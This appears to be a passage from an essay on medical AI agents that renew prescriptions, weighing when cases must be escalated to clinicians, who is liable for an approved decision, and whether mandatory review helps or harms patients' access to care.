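These documents leave two gaps for medical agents. First, their main safeguards depend on what the agent is about to do, but an agent can fail to escalate without doing anything drastic. If a patient asks when to take her tablets and mentions that she fainted, an agent that answers only the question ignores the fainting without taking any irreversible action. Second, the agent usually consults its user or the business that deployed it, who may not be clinicians. The developer of a medical agent therefore has to specify which questions go to a clinician, and which facts require one even when the agent's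 next action looks harmless.

### Who answers for an approved decision

Suppose an agent receives a request to renew ramipril and escalates it to the duty doctor because the patient's potassium is high. The doctor approves the renewal anyway, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

The doctor is usually the first to be held responsible, because she made the decision. In a negligence claim, a court would generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done with the same information, and "the software recommended it" would not be a sufficient defence. A clinic is also usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and it can be at fault itself for how it set up the review. The developer may be liable if its product was defective.

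The details vary by country and state, but the division of responsibility depends largely on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to answer for it |
|---|---|
| The handoff showed the high potassium, and the doctor overlooked it | The doctor, and usually the clinic that employs her |
| The handoff left out the result | The developer or the clinic, and also the doctor if a careful one would have looked it up |
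| The clinic gave the doctor 30 seconds for each case | The clinic, though the doctor may still be liable for approving |
| The agent renewed the drug without escalating | The developer and the clinic, because no clinician made the decision |

Courts have had little opportunity to apply these principles to AI agents. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that accountability and liability were among the leading risks. It described the division of responsibility as unclear and contested. Only 12 of the sources evaluated systems with the features of an agent.

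LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to the source of the agent's uncertainty. If the evidence favoured no single treatment, the clinician who made the final choice would bear more responsibility. If the agent's training data lacked similar patients, the developer would bear more, because it failed to keep the agent within its competence. This would encourage developers to find out what their agents can't do. But the developer also writes the software that classifies the uncertainty, so in doubtful cases it would benefit from attributing the uncertainty to the evidence instead of its training data. Many cases also involve both kinds of uncertainty, which would give the parties another reason to dispute who is responsible.

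Some of the surveyed clinicians rejected sharing any liability. One said they would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any of the blame for its mistakes. Another wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." A doctor who expects to be blamed has a reason to want the agent to escalate more cases, or to refuse to work with it.

### Whether every case should reach a clinician

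LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent that meets their safety conditions has little autonomy left. Such an agent abstains when its confidence is low, involves clinicians according to the kind of uncertainty, and makes its reasoning available for audit. They think it resembles closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent, and they welcome this limit on its autonomy.

Utah's figures suggest this is an overstatement for routine work. The agent would handle most requests alone if doctors there saw only the cases it escalated. But a clinic can't know whether an agent keeps the right cases until clinicians have checked many of the cases it keeps, and until then safe escalation requires much the same work as reviewing every case.

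Review can do more than catch the agent's mistakes. One clinician in the survey pointed out that a practice can use refill requests to see how often a patient comes in and when she is due for follow-up. If an agent renews her tablets correctly for two years, the practice may not notice that she has not had an appointment.

Opponents of mandatory review point to patients who can't get a clinician's attention. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports signs that some people turn to AI because they struggle to get professional care. For these people, the alternative to an unsupervised agent may be a long wait or no treatment.

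Suppose a rural clinic receives 300 renewal requests a week and its only doctor can review 100. If she has to approve every renewal, 200 patients go without, and perhaps 5% of them come to harm when their tablets run out. That is ten people a week. If the agent instead sends her the 100 riskiest requests and renews the other 200 itself, and 1% of those renewals cause harm, two people are harmed. Leaving aside the cases the doctor reviews, mandatory review would be safer only if the agent harmed more than 5% of the patients whose requests it kept. (The figures are invented, and a real clinic would have to measure both rates.)

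Regulators have already allowed AI to work without a specialist. Bracic and colleagues mention a technician-operated tool that the FDA has cleared to diagnose diabetic eye disease autonomously. It can reach patients who have difficulty seeing an eye specialist, but it performs one narrow task, and patients with a positive result still need a referral. A renewal agent, by contrast, covers many drugs and has to detect problems that patients mention in passing.

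LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge other objections to their position. Doctors routinely use treatments that work in trials even though nobody fully understands how. Regulators have let self-driving cars operate under restricted conditions and investigated incidents afterwards, without requiring an explanation of every decision. A narrow list of permitted drugs might therefore protect patients better than a confidence estimate that is unstable in practice. LaRocco and colleagues reply that an agent authorized to prescribe still needs some signal, in each case, of when to stop. A fixed list can't provide that signal, because a drug that is safe for most people may be dangerous for a particular patient.

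The access argument is also weaker if the agent has no clinician to hand over to. A clinic without enough doctors to approve renewals may not have enough to take difficult cases either, and its patients may have fewer recent test results for the agent to check. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only 10.7% of physicians thought prescribing AI would be useful where qualified staff are scarce. But three-quarters of the respondents worked in top-tier hospitals, so they may not have been thinking of places with no doctor.

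The reviewing doctor doesn't have to be on site. A rural clinic could have telehealth physicians approve its prescription renewals, as Utah does for escalated cases. Whether any patients go without care because of the review then depends on how many remote doctors are available, how quickly they respond and who pays them.
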